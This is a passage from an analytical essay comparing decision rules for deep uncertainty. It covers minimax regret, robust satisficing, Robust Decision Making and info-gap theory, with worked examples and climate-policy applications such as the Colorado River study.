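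Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove their systems safe before selling them, since developers know most about the dangers. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

In reply to critics of AI regulation who want to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, they point out that the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whether or not the goal is worth the cost. They also cite Sunstein's earlier book *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which he accepted a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability. The citation is fair but incomplete. His 2024 essay ends by calling strong protective measures reasonable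 when waiting would be imprudent, with AI among his examples, but it also proposes a rough comparison of costs and benefits before anyone applies maximin.

Even if courts accepted the whole argument, a duty of due diligence would require a government to take appropriate measures without specifying what those are. The government might have to investigate the hazard, cooperate with other states and impose some safeguards. A court could find that a state broke the law by doing nothing, but it would still need a way to judge whether a state that spent 1% of its income should have spent 5%.

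## Minimax regret

A society that follows maximin refuses the precaution in the example table because it might fail and leave 18 instead of 20. But if the hazard is one the precaution would have stopped, refusing it means losing 80 instead of 2. Minimax regret accounts for such missed opportunities and, like maximin, uses no probabilities.

Savage suggested the rule in 1951 in a review of a book by Wald. According to Dominitz and Manski, he thought maximin too pessimistic because it considers only the worst states. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the gap between what it yields and what the best available option would have yielded. If w(*c*, *s*) is the welfare from option *c* in state *s*, and *d* stands for any option on the menu, then

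regret of *c* in *s* = (largest w(*d*, *s*) over all *d*) − w(*c*, *s*)

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff any option could achieve in that scenario.

| State of the world | Best available outcome | Regret of Precaution | Regret of Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 100 | 2 | 0 |
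| Hazard that precaution stops | 98 | 0 | 78 |
| Hazard that precaution does not stop | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | 2 | 78 |

Minimax regret therefore picks Precaution. The third row, which determined the choice under maximin, has little influence here. The society loses 80 in that row whatever it does, and calculating regret subtracts that unavoidable loss. The only regret left in the row is the 2 wasted on a precaution that failed.

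### Twice the cost

Clarke (2008), in *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change*, worked out when the rule favours action. He wanted to justify measures such as wildlife corridors, which would let species migrate as the climate warms, even though nobody can estimate the chance that such measures will be needed or will work. Suppose a measure costs *C* and the catastrophe would cost *L*. A government that acts regrets wasting *C* if there is no catastrophe or if the measure fails. A government that does nothing regrets *L* − *C* if the measure would have worked. The government should act if *L* − *C* is more than *C*, which means

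*L* > 2*C*

Clarke calls minimax regret a sensible "insurance" heuristic because it recommends buying protection that is cheap relative to the possible loss. The rule also makes the loose form of the insurance argument valid. That argument requires a precaution to cost little compared with the loss, and under minimax regret "little" means less than half the loss, whatever the loss's probability.

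In a later working paper, *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, Clarke (2015) applied the same test to cutting global emissions. He found that the estimates in the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report, pass the test, while the results from the economist Richard Tol's later literature survey are much more mixed.

Clarke's earlier article says that the rule implicitly treats the states as equally probable. This is not quite right for his own table. Three equally likely states would give the measure a one-third chance of being useful, and expected value would then favour it only if *L* were more than 3*C*. To find the probability that does match the rule, let *p* be the chance that the measure averts the loss. Expected value favours acting when

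*p*(*L* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

This reduces to *L* > 2*C* when *p* is one half. In a choice between acting and not acting, minimax regret therefore gives the same result as assuming that the precaution has an even chance of being useful. Listing more states in which the money is wasted doesn't change this, because each produces the same regret of *C*. Clarke (2015) notes that deleting the state in which policy fails also leaves the condition unchanged.

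An even chance of catastrophe is a very pessimistic assumption. A society following the rule would pay up to 40 for a precaution that never fails and averts a loss of 80. If the hazard had a probability of 1%, a risk-neutral society would pay at most 0.80, and one with relative risk aversion of 2 would pay at most 3.85. Viewed as insurance, the rule can therefore justify a premium fifty times the expected loss. The assumption can also be too optimistic. At a price of 41, the rule rejects the precaution even if the hazard is nearly certain.

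Under minimax regret, precautions against several hazards can take up most of a society's wealth. Take the earlier example of ten hazards, at most one of which can occur, but raise the price of each precaution from 3.8 to 7.2. Buying all ten costs 72, which is the regret if no hazard occurs. If the society buys none and a hazard occurs, the regret is 72.8, the loss of 80 minus the 7.2 that the right precaution would have cost. Minimax regret therefore favors buying all ten, which leaves the society with 28 in every state. If each hazard has a 1% probability, a society with relative risk aversion of 2 would pay at most 28.6 for all ten.

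For human extinction, the rule sets no practical limit on spending. At $10 million per life, the loss of 340 million Americans comes to $3,400 trillion, so Clarke's condition would allow spending up to $1,700 trillion on a programme that might prevent it. That is almost 60 times American GDP, which is about $29 trillion. Dominitz and Manski's paper on artificial superintelligence discusses minimax regret, but it concerns whether machine learning can cope with missing data, such as the incomes of people who do not answer surveys, and does not apply the rule to policy on the dangers of AI.

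These figures all measure regret in units of wealth. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but minimax regret also depends on the size of the differences between them. With logarithmic utility, the most the society should pay for the fallible precaution in the example falls to 15.3, because wasting money reduces utility more when only 20 is left. If relative risk aversion is above about 7.6, losing 2 out of the last 20 becomes the largest regret in the table, and the rule switches to Wait even at the original price of 2.

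### When the probability has a range

The assumption of an even chance comes from claiming to know nothing about the probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) considers a doctor who knows a little more. The doctor must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and knows only that the probability of illness lies in some range. Each probability in the range is a possible state, and regret is the difference in average welfare between the better option at that probability and the chosen one. If the treatment would neutralise the disease, a doctor following minimax regret acts as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. When the range runs from 0 to 100%, the midpoint is one half, as in Clarke's condition.

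Suppose the chance of a hazard that the precaution would stop is between 1% and 5%. The largest regret is 1.2 for buying the precaution, at 1%, and 2 for waiting, at 5%. Buying is therefore the minimax regret choice, consistent with the midpoint of 3% being above the break-even probability of 2.5%. For a range of 0 to 3%, the midpoint is 1.5% and the minimax regret choice is to wait, although the maxmin expected utility choice is to buy. In this two-option case, minimax regret leads to the same choice as Farber's compromise with equal weight on the pessimistic and optimistic estimates.

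This version is much more reasonable than the original. With a range of 0 to 2%, the society would pay no more than 0.80, the same as if it knew the probability to be 1%. If Sunstein is right that officials can usually defend some range, it is also the version they could use most often. But the midpoint depends only on the two ends of the range, so anyone who feels obliged to include Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% for AI doom will again act as if the probability were about 50%.

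### Side benefits and mixed policies

Some precautions pay off even if the hazard never appears. Planting trees to protect wildlife from climate change, for example, can also reduce the salt in farmland. Clarke shows that a side benefit of *B* in every state lowers the net cost of acting, so the condition becomes

*L* > 2(*C* − *B*)

(His text prints the inequality reversed, but his table of regrets gives this one.) If the precaution in the example brought a benefit of 1 in every state, a loss of 2, rather than 4, would be enough to justify it.

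The result is stranger when the benefit comes only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the society can also buy a more flexible precaution that costs 3, works against the same hazards, and yields a benefit of 2.9 if no hazard appears.

| State of the world | Original precaution | Flexible precaution | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 98 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Hazard that precaution stops | 98 | 97 | 20 |
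| Hazard that precaution does not stop | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 3 | 78 |

The rule chooses the original precaution, even though the flexible precaution is better by 1.9 in the first row, which has a probability of 98%, and worse by only 1 in the others. The flexible precaution's side benefit doesn't affect the choice because its largest regret is in the third row, where the benefit doesn't occur.

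Clarke concludes that the rule favours the cheaper, specialised policy however large the side benefit is. This is slightly too strong, because his table assumes that doing nothing is best when there is no catastrophe. If the benefit were 5, the flexible precaution would leave 102 in the first row, and the specialised one would have a regret of 4. The rule would then favour the flexible precaution, whose largest regret is still 3. But a society that knew the probabilities would choose the flexible precaution over the specialised one for any benefit above about 1.02.

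In Clarke's analysis, a mixture of the two precautions costs more than the cheaper one and less than the other, so if both can fail together, its largest regret is higher than that of the cheaper one alone. He finds a case for mixing only when the combination is sure to work although each precaution might fail by itself. His calculation understates that case because his table leaves out one regret. If the cheaper precaution misses a hazard that the combination would have stopped, a government that relied on the cheaper one regrets nearly the whole loss.

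Manski recommends a different kind of mixture, between acting and not acting. In work from 2009 he considered a planner who must treat a large number of similar patients without knowing which of two treatments is better. The planner can give each treatment to part of the group, much as an investor holds several assets. Suppose the society in the example can buy any fraction *f* of the precaution, and that each fraction costs and protects in proportion. Its regret is 2*f* if the money is wasted and 78(1 − *f*) if the precaution would have worked. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

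2*f* = 78(1 − *f*), so *f* = 97.5%

The largest regret is then 1.95, only slightly less than the 2 from buying the whole precaution. The reduction is much larger for more expensive measures. If full protection cost 40, buying half of it would reduce the largest regret from 40 to 20.

Clarke and Manski reach different conclusions about mixing because the options they consider differ in when they fail. A government choosing between two precautions regrets both if no hazard appears, so combining them does not spread the risk of regret. A government choosing between acting and waiting regrets acting in some states and waiting in others, so a compromise limits its regret in each. The compromise requires a precaution that works in proportion to its scale. Vaccination can meet this condition because a city can vaccinate half its people, whereas half of an asteroid deflection would probably save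 nobody.

### Applications to climate policy

In slides for a 2017 symposium on carbon prices, van der Ploeg (2017) recast Pascal's wager as a choice about taxing carbon, with payoffs given as percentages of world output in 2015. If mainstream climate science is right, the payoff is 17 with a carbon tax and 0 without one. If climate deniers are right, it is 34 with the tax and 41 without. The largest regret is therefore 7 with the tax and 17 without it, so minimax regret favours taxing. Maximin also favours the tax, because it raises the worst payoff from 0 to 17. The table omits the case in which warming is real but the tax fails to help, and if that case were included, maximin could favour not taxing.

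Rezai and Van der Ploeg (2017) compared the rules across several climate models, including a sceptical one. They found that maximin leads to substantial caution, minimax regret to moderate caution, and maximax, the most optimistic rule, to no climate policy. In the example table, however, minimax regret is more cautious than maximin. Which of the two is more cautious depends on whether the policy can fail.

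Researchers have also used minimax regret in larger models that combine the economy and the climate. Iverson (2012), in *Communicating Trade-offs amid Controversial Science*, considered stakeholders who must agree on a climate target although experts disagree about which model is right. He framed the choice as a balance between two goals, each the main concern of one side in the debate. According to Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Iverson applied the rule to a 2007 version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model. He treated three things as deeply uncertain: the weights on environmental protection and economic growth, climate sensitivity, and the amount of damage from warming.

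Such calculations are demanding because the analyst must find the best policy in every state before working out any policy's regret. In 2016 Cai and Alan Sanstad published a more efficient method and used it to study emissions cuts in the energy sector when economists disagree about how new technology develops. In 2017 Cai and two other co-authors applied the same approach to investment in agricultural research under different scenarios for population and income.

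The study with the most detailed results is DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad's *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022). They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to make 42 possible states. The most sensitive model predicts about 55% more warming per tonne of carbon than the least sensitive. For each state, they calculated the emissions path with the lowest total cost, counting both emissions cuts and climate damage. The options were those 42 paths and a policy of no cuts.

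DeCanio and colleagues repeated the analysis for nine combinations of assumptions about the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In all nine, the minimax-regret choice was a path designed for a discount rate of 2%. Even under the most sensitive climate model, peak warming above the 1900–10 level stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine. The other two both assumed the highest cost of cutting emissions. Warming peaked 118 to 149 years after the start. With no cuts, warming in one of the more sensitive models eventually reached 14.7°C.

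The table shows the largest regret of several policies under the middle assumptions, in the model's units of discounted cost. All but the last assume the same climate model.

| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Best path for a 1% discount rate | 0.505 |
| Best path for a 2% discount rate | 0.273 |
| Best path for a 3% discount rate | 0.919 |
| Best path for a 5% discount rate | 2.854 |
| Best path for a 7% discount rate | 5.128 |
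| No cuts | 44.2 |

DeCanio and colleagues present the result as a new reason to use a low discount rate. They also suggest that minimax regret could help build consensus, because it limits how far policy departs from what anyone in a divided population considers best. This is appealing when people disagree about how much future generations matter, since no experiment can settle that question.

However, the calculation gives more influence to people who favour low discount rates. At a low rate, damage in later centuries counts for much more, so every mistake looks larger. Under one set of assumptions, making no cuts costs 0.79% of the discounted value of future world output at a rate of 5%, and 42% at a rate of 1%. People who favour high rates therefore have small regrets, and the rule gives their views little weight. Their regrets could match those of people who favour low rates only if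 a policy imposed enormous present costs.

The finding that favours 2% depends partly on the lowest rate in the range, which is 1%. Without that rate, the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues published for the middle assumptions favour a policy designed for 3%, which has a maximum regret of 0.133. The best policy designed for 2% has a maximum of 0.152. They chose 1% as an approximation of zero because their optimisation problem has no solution at a rate of zero.

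DeCanio and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is simple, and that in it the government commits to a path at the outset and does not revise it as new information arrives. They add that some paths remove more carbon from the air than the world emits, which would require technology that does not yet exist on the necessary scale.

### Adding a third option

The main theoretical objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can affect the choice between two others. Suppose the society in the example could also develop the technology faster. Its wealth would then be 180 if there is no hazard and zero if there is one.

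| State of the world | Precaution | Wait | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 98 (regret 82) | 100 (regret 80) | 180 (regret 0) |
| Hazard that precaution stops | 98 (regret 0) | 20 (regret 78) | 0 (regret 98) |
| Hazard that precaution does not stop | 18 (regret 2) | 20 (regret 0) | 0 (regret 20) |
| Largest regret | 82 | 80 | 98 |

Adding Accelerate makes the rule choose Wait and reverses its earlier ranking of Precaution above Wait, even though the outcomes of those two options and the evidence about them have not changed.

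The reversal happens because Accelerate would have been the best choice if there were no hazard, so the largest regret for both of the other options is in the first row. Precaution is worse than Wait by only 2 in that row, but the rule compares only each option's largest regret, so the 78 that Precaution saves in the second row no longer affects the choice. The reversal occurs whenever Accelerate yields more than 176 and less than 198 without a hazard. Above 198, the rule selects Accelerate. An option that is dominated by another on the menu cannot cause such a reversal, because it never raises the best available outcome in any state.

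Expected value does not have this problem, because an option's average outcome is the same whatever else is on the menu. (With the table's probabilities it would choose Accelerate, at 176.4, which many people will find a worse fault.)

An official who prefers to wait could exploit the menu of options by proposing an acceleration programme that no one supports. Opponents might reply that the programme isn't feasible, and the argument about precaution would then become an argument about feasibility.

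The mathematician John Milnor showed in *Games Against Nature* (1954) that every rule of this sort has some comparable weakness. He assumed that a rule should rank all the options, treat the states alike when nothing is known about their probabilities, and prefer an option that is better in every state. He then considered further conditions, including these:

- Adding an option should not change the ranking of the options already there.
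- Adding the same amount to every option's outcome in one state should not change the ranking.
- Splitting a state into two identical states should not change the ranking.

Each condition seems reasonable, but no rule can meet all three together with the basic assumptions. Minimax regret breaks the first, as Accelerate shows.

Maximin violates the second. Suppose other countries promise the society 80 in aid after any catastrophe that the precaution would not have stopped, whichever option it has chosen. The outcomes in the third row rise to 98 and 100, and the maximin choice changes from Wait to Precaution. The regrets in that row stay at 2 and 0, so the minimax regret choice does not change.

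A rule that treats all states as equally likely breaks the third condition. With the original three states it picks Precaution, but dividing "no hazard" into 39 versions that differ only in the weather changes its choice to Wait. A chooser who assigns unequal probabilities can avoid this, but must then give up the assumption that nothing is known about which state is more likely.

The econometrician Jörg Stoye later gave axioms for minimax regret in a more modern framework, where choosing between minimax regret and maximin again means choosing which condition to give up. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that unchosen options should not affect the choice. Maximin satisfies that principle but violates another kind of independence, which requires the choice to stay the same if a coin toss might replace every option with the same fixed outcome.

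Manski's defence is that a decision maker faces only one actual menu of options. Dominitz and Manski aim to improve real decisions, and they distinguish this from the aim of theorists who value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A doctor choosing between two treatments need not worry about what she would have done if there were a third. On this view, a rule that does well with the real options is not flawed just because its advice would differ with other options.

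The reply is convincing for the doctor, whose options are largely fixed by the treatments medicine has to offer, but less so for a government, whose officials draw up the list of options and can argue about what belongs on it. The climate study by DeCanio and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. They measured regret against the best of all feasible emissions paths in each state, so adding another feasible path to the options being compared could not raise the benchmark. Officials could likewise measure regret against everything the society could do, not only the proposals in front of them. They would still have to agree on what is feasible, which is difficult for technologies that no one has built.

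### Which states to include

The list of states can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose someone adds a row to the original table in which the precaution itself causes the catastrophe. In that state, Precaution yields 18 and Wait yields 100, so the regret from Precaution is 82. This exceeds 78, the largest regret from waiting, so the rule switches to Wait. It would switch even if everyone thought the new possibility had less than one chance in a billion.

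Clarke criticises expected value for resembling Pascal's wager, but minimax regret is more exposed to this problem because it can favour a precaution whenever the possible loss is more than twice the cost of preventing it. If the victim of Pascal's mugger listed the mugger's honesty as a possible state, the mugger would only have to promise more than double the contents of the wallet, not an astronomical reward.

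The only protection against far-fetched states is to leave them off the list. Clarke accepts that minimax and minimax regret are therefore not entirely free of probabilities, since choosing the plausible states involves an implicit threshold. A government that adopts minimax regret to avoid estimating a probability still has to decide which states are too improbable to include. This decision has large effects, because a state just above the threshold gets full weight and one just below it gets none.

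Omitting states can also make a policy look safer than it is. Dominitz and Manski point out that the six climate models in the earlier studies, which Manski co-wrote, could all be wrong. If warming might exceed all six forecasts, those studies are too optimistic.

Dominitz and Manski propose replacing the sharp line between possible and impossible states with a *degree of membership*, a number from 0 to 1 for how fully a state belongs on the list of possible states. The decision maker multiplies each regret by its state's degree of membership and applies the rule as before. They also allow an unlabelled state for surprises. The decision maker must set a limit on how much better one option could do than another in that state, but does not have to describe the state itself. A regulator who thinks surprises would mostly hurt one of two policies could use such a limit to justify choosing the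 other.

They show that if this weighted form of minimax regret chooses the option that is best in some state, it sensibly keeps that choice when the state is given a higher weight. Weighted maximin can fail to do so.

Dominitz and Manski insist that these weights are not probabilities, and they need not add up to one. In the example, however, they work much like probabilities. If the other states have full membership and the stoppable hazard has weight *m*, the largest weighted regret is 2 for Precaution and 78*m* for Wait, so the rule selects Precaution when *m* is above 2/78, or about 2.6%. On expected value, Precaution breaks even at a probability of 2.5%, which is the same fraction expressed as odds (2 to 78). An official who cannot say whether the probability is above 2.5% may find it just as hard to say whether the weight is above 2.6%. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real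 decision makers find degrees of membership useful.

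## Robust satisficing and Robust Decision Making

Officials may know a good deal about how a precaution could fail even if they cannot tell whether its chance of averting a catastrophe is above 2.5%. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, builds on that knowledge. Analysts test a policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to fix it.

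Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for studying a choice. Its developers usually pair it with a decision rule, *robust satisficing*, which favours the option that meets a chosen standard across the widest range of plausible futures. The term "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who described people who stop searching once they find something good enough. A government could follow the RDM procedure and then choose by another rule. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) quotes Lempert and colleagues as writing that "RDM does not determine the best strategy".

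### How the procedure works

Traditional scenario planners write two or three detailed stories about the future and ask how an organisation would cope with each. Robust Decision Making (RDM) instead runs a computer model a very large number of times. RAND describes it as an iterative process in which the people affected by the decision take part.

1. The participants frame the choice. They list the policies open to them, the uncertain factors outside their control and the measures of success, and they agree on one or more models that connect these.
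2. Analysts run each policy through many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. They do not need to say how likely any future is.
3. A statistical search, called scenario discovery, looks through the results for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The participants compare what the policies achieve and what they cost.
5. They use the failures to design better policies, add futures that might defeat those, and repeat the process.

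In an ordinary analysis, experts settle on a forecast and then calculate which policy is best. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), participants put off debating forecasts until they know which disagreements affect the choice of policy. If a policy fails only when two particular conditions occur together, for example, the experts can limit their debate to those conditions.

Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts should still look for the policy with the highest expected utility when risks are well defined.

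### A study of the Colorado River

One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began a study of its next fifty years. Demand was rising, and climate models gave different projections of how much water the river would carry.

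The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how officials would operate the reservoirs. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. For each future, the Bureau's model simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060.

The study tracked water supply, hydropower, recreation and ecosystem health, but its search for weaknesses focused on two measures. The upper states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year flow downstream, averaged over any ten-year period. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

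Existing management failed on both measures in many futures. Scenario discovery identified two conditions that together made the lower states vulnerable: a long-term average river flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record, so they were plausible. The upper states were vulnerable to a decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections.

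The participants then assembled four packages of remedies. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the measures in these two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In the simulations, managers added measures when reservoir levels or river flows fell below set thresholds. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that desalinating groundwater and saving water in cities and on farms were consistently effective. Desalinating seawater, managing watersheds and storing water underground involved harder trade-offs, and might be needed in futures that required more investment.

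The states could agree that their current plans would fail in a long drought without agreeing on how likely one was. But they still had to decide how much to pay for protection, which they could not work out from the list of failures. They also had a detailed model of the system they were managing, an advantage that planners for new technologies usually lack.

### Stress-testing the example

The same steps work on the example table, with expected wealth as the measure of success. Let *a* be the chance of a hazard that the precaution would stop and *b* the chance of a hazard that it would not stop. Suppose each could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and the society wants expected wealth of at least 90.

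Precaution: 98 − 80*b* ≥ 90, so *b* can be at most 10%

Wait: 100 − 80*a* − 80*b* ≥ 90, so *a* + *b* can be at most 12.5%

Precaution meets the standard in 50% of the range and Wait in about 20%, so robust satisficing selects Precaution.

The inequalities also show where each option fails. Precaution's only weakness is the hazards it cannot stop. A society might therefore look for a better precaution, perhaps one that costs 4 units of wealth instead of 2 but also stops half of the hazards that the original cannot. Expected wealth would then be 96 − 40*b*, which meets the standard whenever *b* is at most 15%, or across 75% of the range. The better precaution costs 2 more units in every future, so it gives higher expected wealth than the original only if *b* is above 5%.

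This seems the most useful part of the method. Maximin and minimax regret rank the options on a list but don't generate new ones. Someone who maximises expected value would also want to know about the better precaution.

The verdict between the two original options is much less secure, because it depends on the standard and on the range.

| Required expected wealth | Range for each hazard | Precaution meets it in | Wait meets it in |
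|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0–20% | 50% | 20% |
| 97 | 0–20% | 6% | 2% |
| 99 | 0–20% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 90 | 0–2% | 100% | 100% |
| 97 | 0–2% | 63% | 99% |

Precaution leaves at most 98, so it can never meet a higher standard. A society that insists on 99 will therefore wait, although waiting almost always falls short of 99 too. At a standard of 97, robust satisficing selects Precaution if the hazards range up to 20% and Wait if they range up to 2%. Officials who already know which option they want can probably find a reasonable-sounding standard and range that select it.

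Analysts can guard against this by publishing results for many standards and ranges, as in the table. Readers can then see what the choice depends on, but they have to make the choice themselves.

### Counting futures

The range affects the answer because "50% of the range" counts every combination of *a* and *b* equally. This is equivalent to a uniform probability distribution, under which each hazard has an average chance of 10%. With both hazards at 10%, the expected wealth is 90 for Precaution and 84 for Wait. A society that was initially unwilling to name a probability has in effect assumed 10%, which is four times the break-even probability.

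As in Jones's simulations, the result also depends on the scale on which futures are weighted equally. Suppose the analysts space their futures evenly by order of magnitude from 0.02% to 20%, running as many cases between 0.02% and 0.2% as between 2% and 20%. Precaution then meets the standard of 90 in 90% of cases and Wait in 83%. The change in spacing nearly closes the large gap between the two options without any new evidence about the hazards.

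Mogensen and Thorstad find this reliance on equal weights in the method's predecessors. Lempert has named Martin Starr's 1966 "domain criterion" as an inspiration. The criterion gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and selects the option that is best under the most assignments. In the example, it selects Precaution, which is best whenever *a* is above 2.5%, or across 87.5% of the range. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and two co-authors proposed counting the acceptable outcomes that an initial decision leaves open. They noted that this was equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely and giving acceptable ones a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0.

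On that reading, robust satisficing is a special case of maximising expected utility, with a very crude utility function. A society that requires an outcome of at least 90 treats 89 as no better than zero and 100 as no better than 90.

Counting isn't always necessary. If the society applies the standard of 90 directly to the three rows of the table, without any probabilities, Precaution meets it in the first two rows and Wait only in the first. Precaution therefore ranks higher under any weighting that gives the second state some weight. But the ranking depends on the standard. If the society requires only 19, Wait meets the standard in every row and Precaution fails in the third, where it leaves 18.

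### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another form of robust satisficing, *info-gap decision theory*. The analyst starts from a best estimate and considers increasingly large errors in it. An option's robustness is the largest error at which even the worst case still meets the standard, rather than a count of futures. The rule selects the option with the greatest robustness. Engineers have used the theory for structures under uncertain loads, and conservationists have used it for protecting an endangered parrot.

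In the example, take the original probabilities of 1% for each hazard as the best estimate, and let each be wrong by up to *h*. The worst case is that both are too low by the full amount. For a standard of 90:

Precaution: 98 − 80(0.01 + *h*) ≥ 90, so *h* can be up to 9 percentage points

Wait: 100 − 160(0.01 + *h*) ≥ 90, so *h* can be up to 5.25 percentage points

Precaution can tolerate the larger error, so the rule selects it. The selection changes at a standard of 96. At 97, the tolerable errors shrink to 0.25 points for Precaution and about 0.9 for Wait, so the rule selects Wait.

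The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory starts its search at the best estimate, although Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be badly wrong. The search stops at the first failure, so results further away make no difference. At the standard of 97, for instance, info-gap theory ranks Wait above Precaution because Wait does better close to 1%, but Precaution meets the standard in more than three times as much of the full range up to 20%. Sniedovich called the approach "voodoo decision theory". He also showed that its robustness calculation can be written as a maximin problem, although Ben-Haim had denied that it was a worst-case analysis.

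Ben-Haim replies that ordinary maximin needs a worst case for the whole problem, but under severe uncertainty there may be no limit to how bad outcomes can get. Info-gap theory instead measures how wrong the best estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Other defenders add that no better estimate is available, and that it is useful to know how wrong this one can be.

That defence is persuasive for a bridge, whose engineers can usually estimate the loads to within a modest error. It is weaker where experts disagree about the starting estimate. For example, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the existential risk from AI at 20% and 0.12%. A search that starts at one of these figures may never reach the other, so the two groups could do the same calculation correctly and get different answers.

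### A rival to expected utility, or an aid to it?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is meant as a standard of rational choice, which would make it a rival to maximising expected utility, or as a practical shortcut that tends to lead fallible people to good decisions. Someone who believes in expected utility could use the shortcut without contradiction, much as an investor who wants the highest return might follow a simple rule for spreading money across investments.

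Robust satisficing can be defended as a shortcut only if it has a record of success. Lempert and colleagues themselves say that the benefits of RDM must be tested empirically. Mogensen and Thorstad think there is little evidence so far, because the methods are young and the decisions take decades to play out. The ample evidence that conventional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty does not show that RDM does better than other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must come from intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

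Requiring evidence that RDM produces better decisions on average may be too strict a test of the procedure, as distinct from the decision rule. The Colorado planners learned which droughts would make their plans fail, and that was worth knowing with or without such evidence.

The intuition behind the rule is that a policy can be optimal under a government's best guess about the probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence allows. The philosopher John Broome has advised governments to use their best guess anyway and maximise expected value. To many people, that seems reckless when so little evidence supports the guess.

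Mogensen and Thorstad show that the same complaint applies to several rules for sets of probabilities. They compare the set to a committee whose members each hold one of its distributions. Maxmin expected utility scores each policy by the views of the member most pessimistic about it, and Farber's compromise uses the views of a pessimist and an optimist. Neither rule takes account of the moderates in between.

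Their main illustration is a 2000 study by David Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. Robalino and Lempert measured regret and found that the combination could beat the tax alone when energy users differed from one another and the technology either became cheaper at scale or spread as people learned from using it. A rule that allowed any policy favoured by at least one committee member would probably allow all three, while one that required unanimity would probably allow none.

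A supporter of robustness wants to say that most of the committee approves of a policy. But a committee with infinitely many members has no natural majority, so "most" requires some way of weighting them. If the weights are probabilities, an argument from Savage applies. Anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them into a single figure, like the 10% in the example, which restores the single distribution that RDM was supposed to avoid.

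Supporters can answer that the weights are not probabilities, because no distribution in the set is uniquely right. On this view, when evidence is thin, the correct state of mind is imprecise, and the whole set of distributions represents it. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will convince. Writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. Most RDM studies also count futures, not distributions. Exactly one future will happen, so weights on futures look very much like ordinary probabilities.

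The objection applies most strongly when an analyst cites a policy's success in 80% of futures as a reason to adopt it. It is weaker when the analyst reports only the conditions under which the policy fails, as in the description of the droughts, because that report does not depend on the share of futures in which the policy succeeds.

### Good enough or best?

Defenders of robust satisficing also have to explain why a government should settle for "good enough". Simon's reason was that searching takes time and effort, but this doesn't apply once the policies have been analysed and can be compared. Taken literally, the rule can even permit dominated options. For instance, the overpriced precaution that costs 5 reaches 90 in the same two states as the one that costs 2, so a rule that only counts successes ranks them equally. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a necessary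 condition, so that a government can still rule out dominated options among those that pass.

They also offer a better reason for using a standard, from the theory of voting. Starr's criterion resembles an election in which each committee member votes for one favourite. If 60% prefer the combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if someone splits the combination into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find acceptable, so both versions can keep all the combination's supporters. This matters for policy because officials can divide any proposal into as many variants as they like.

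The advantage holds only if the standard is fixed in advance. RDM studies usually define success as small regret, which depends on the other options available, as it does under minimax regret. If the society in the example accepts regret of up to 2 in expected wealth, Precaution passes everywhere in the range up to 20%, and Wait passes in a quarter of it. If the society can also choose Accelerate, the option that leaves 180 if there is no hazard and nothing if there is one, neither Precaution nor Wait passes anywhere in that range. Adding Accelerate doesn't change their scores of 50% and 20% under the fixed standard of 90.

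Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it, but it would not add to any policy's regret.

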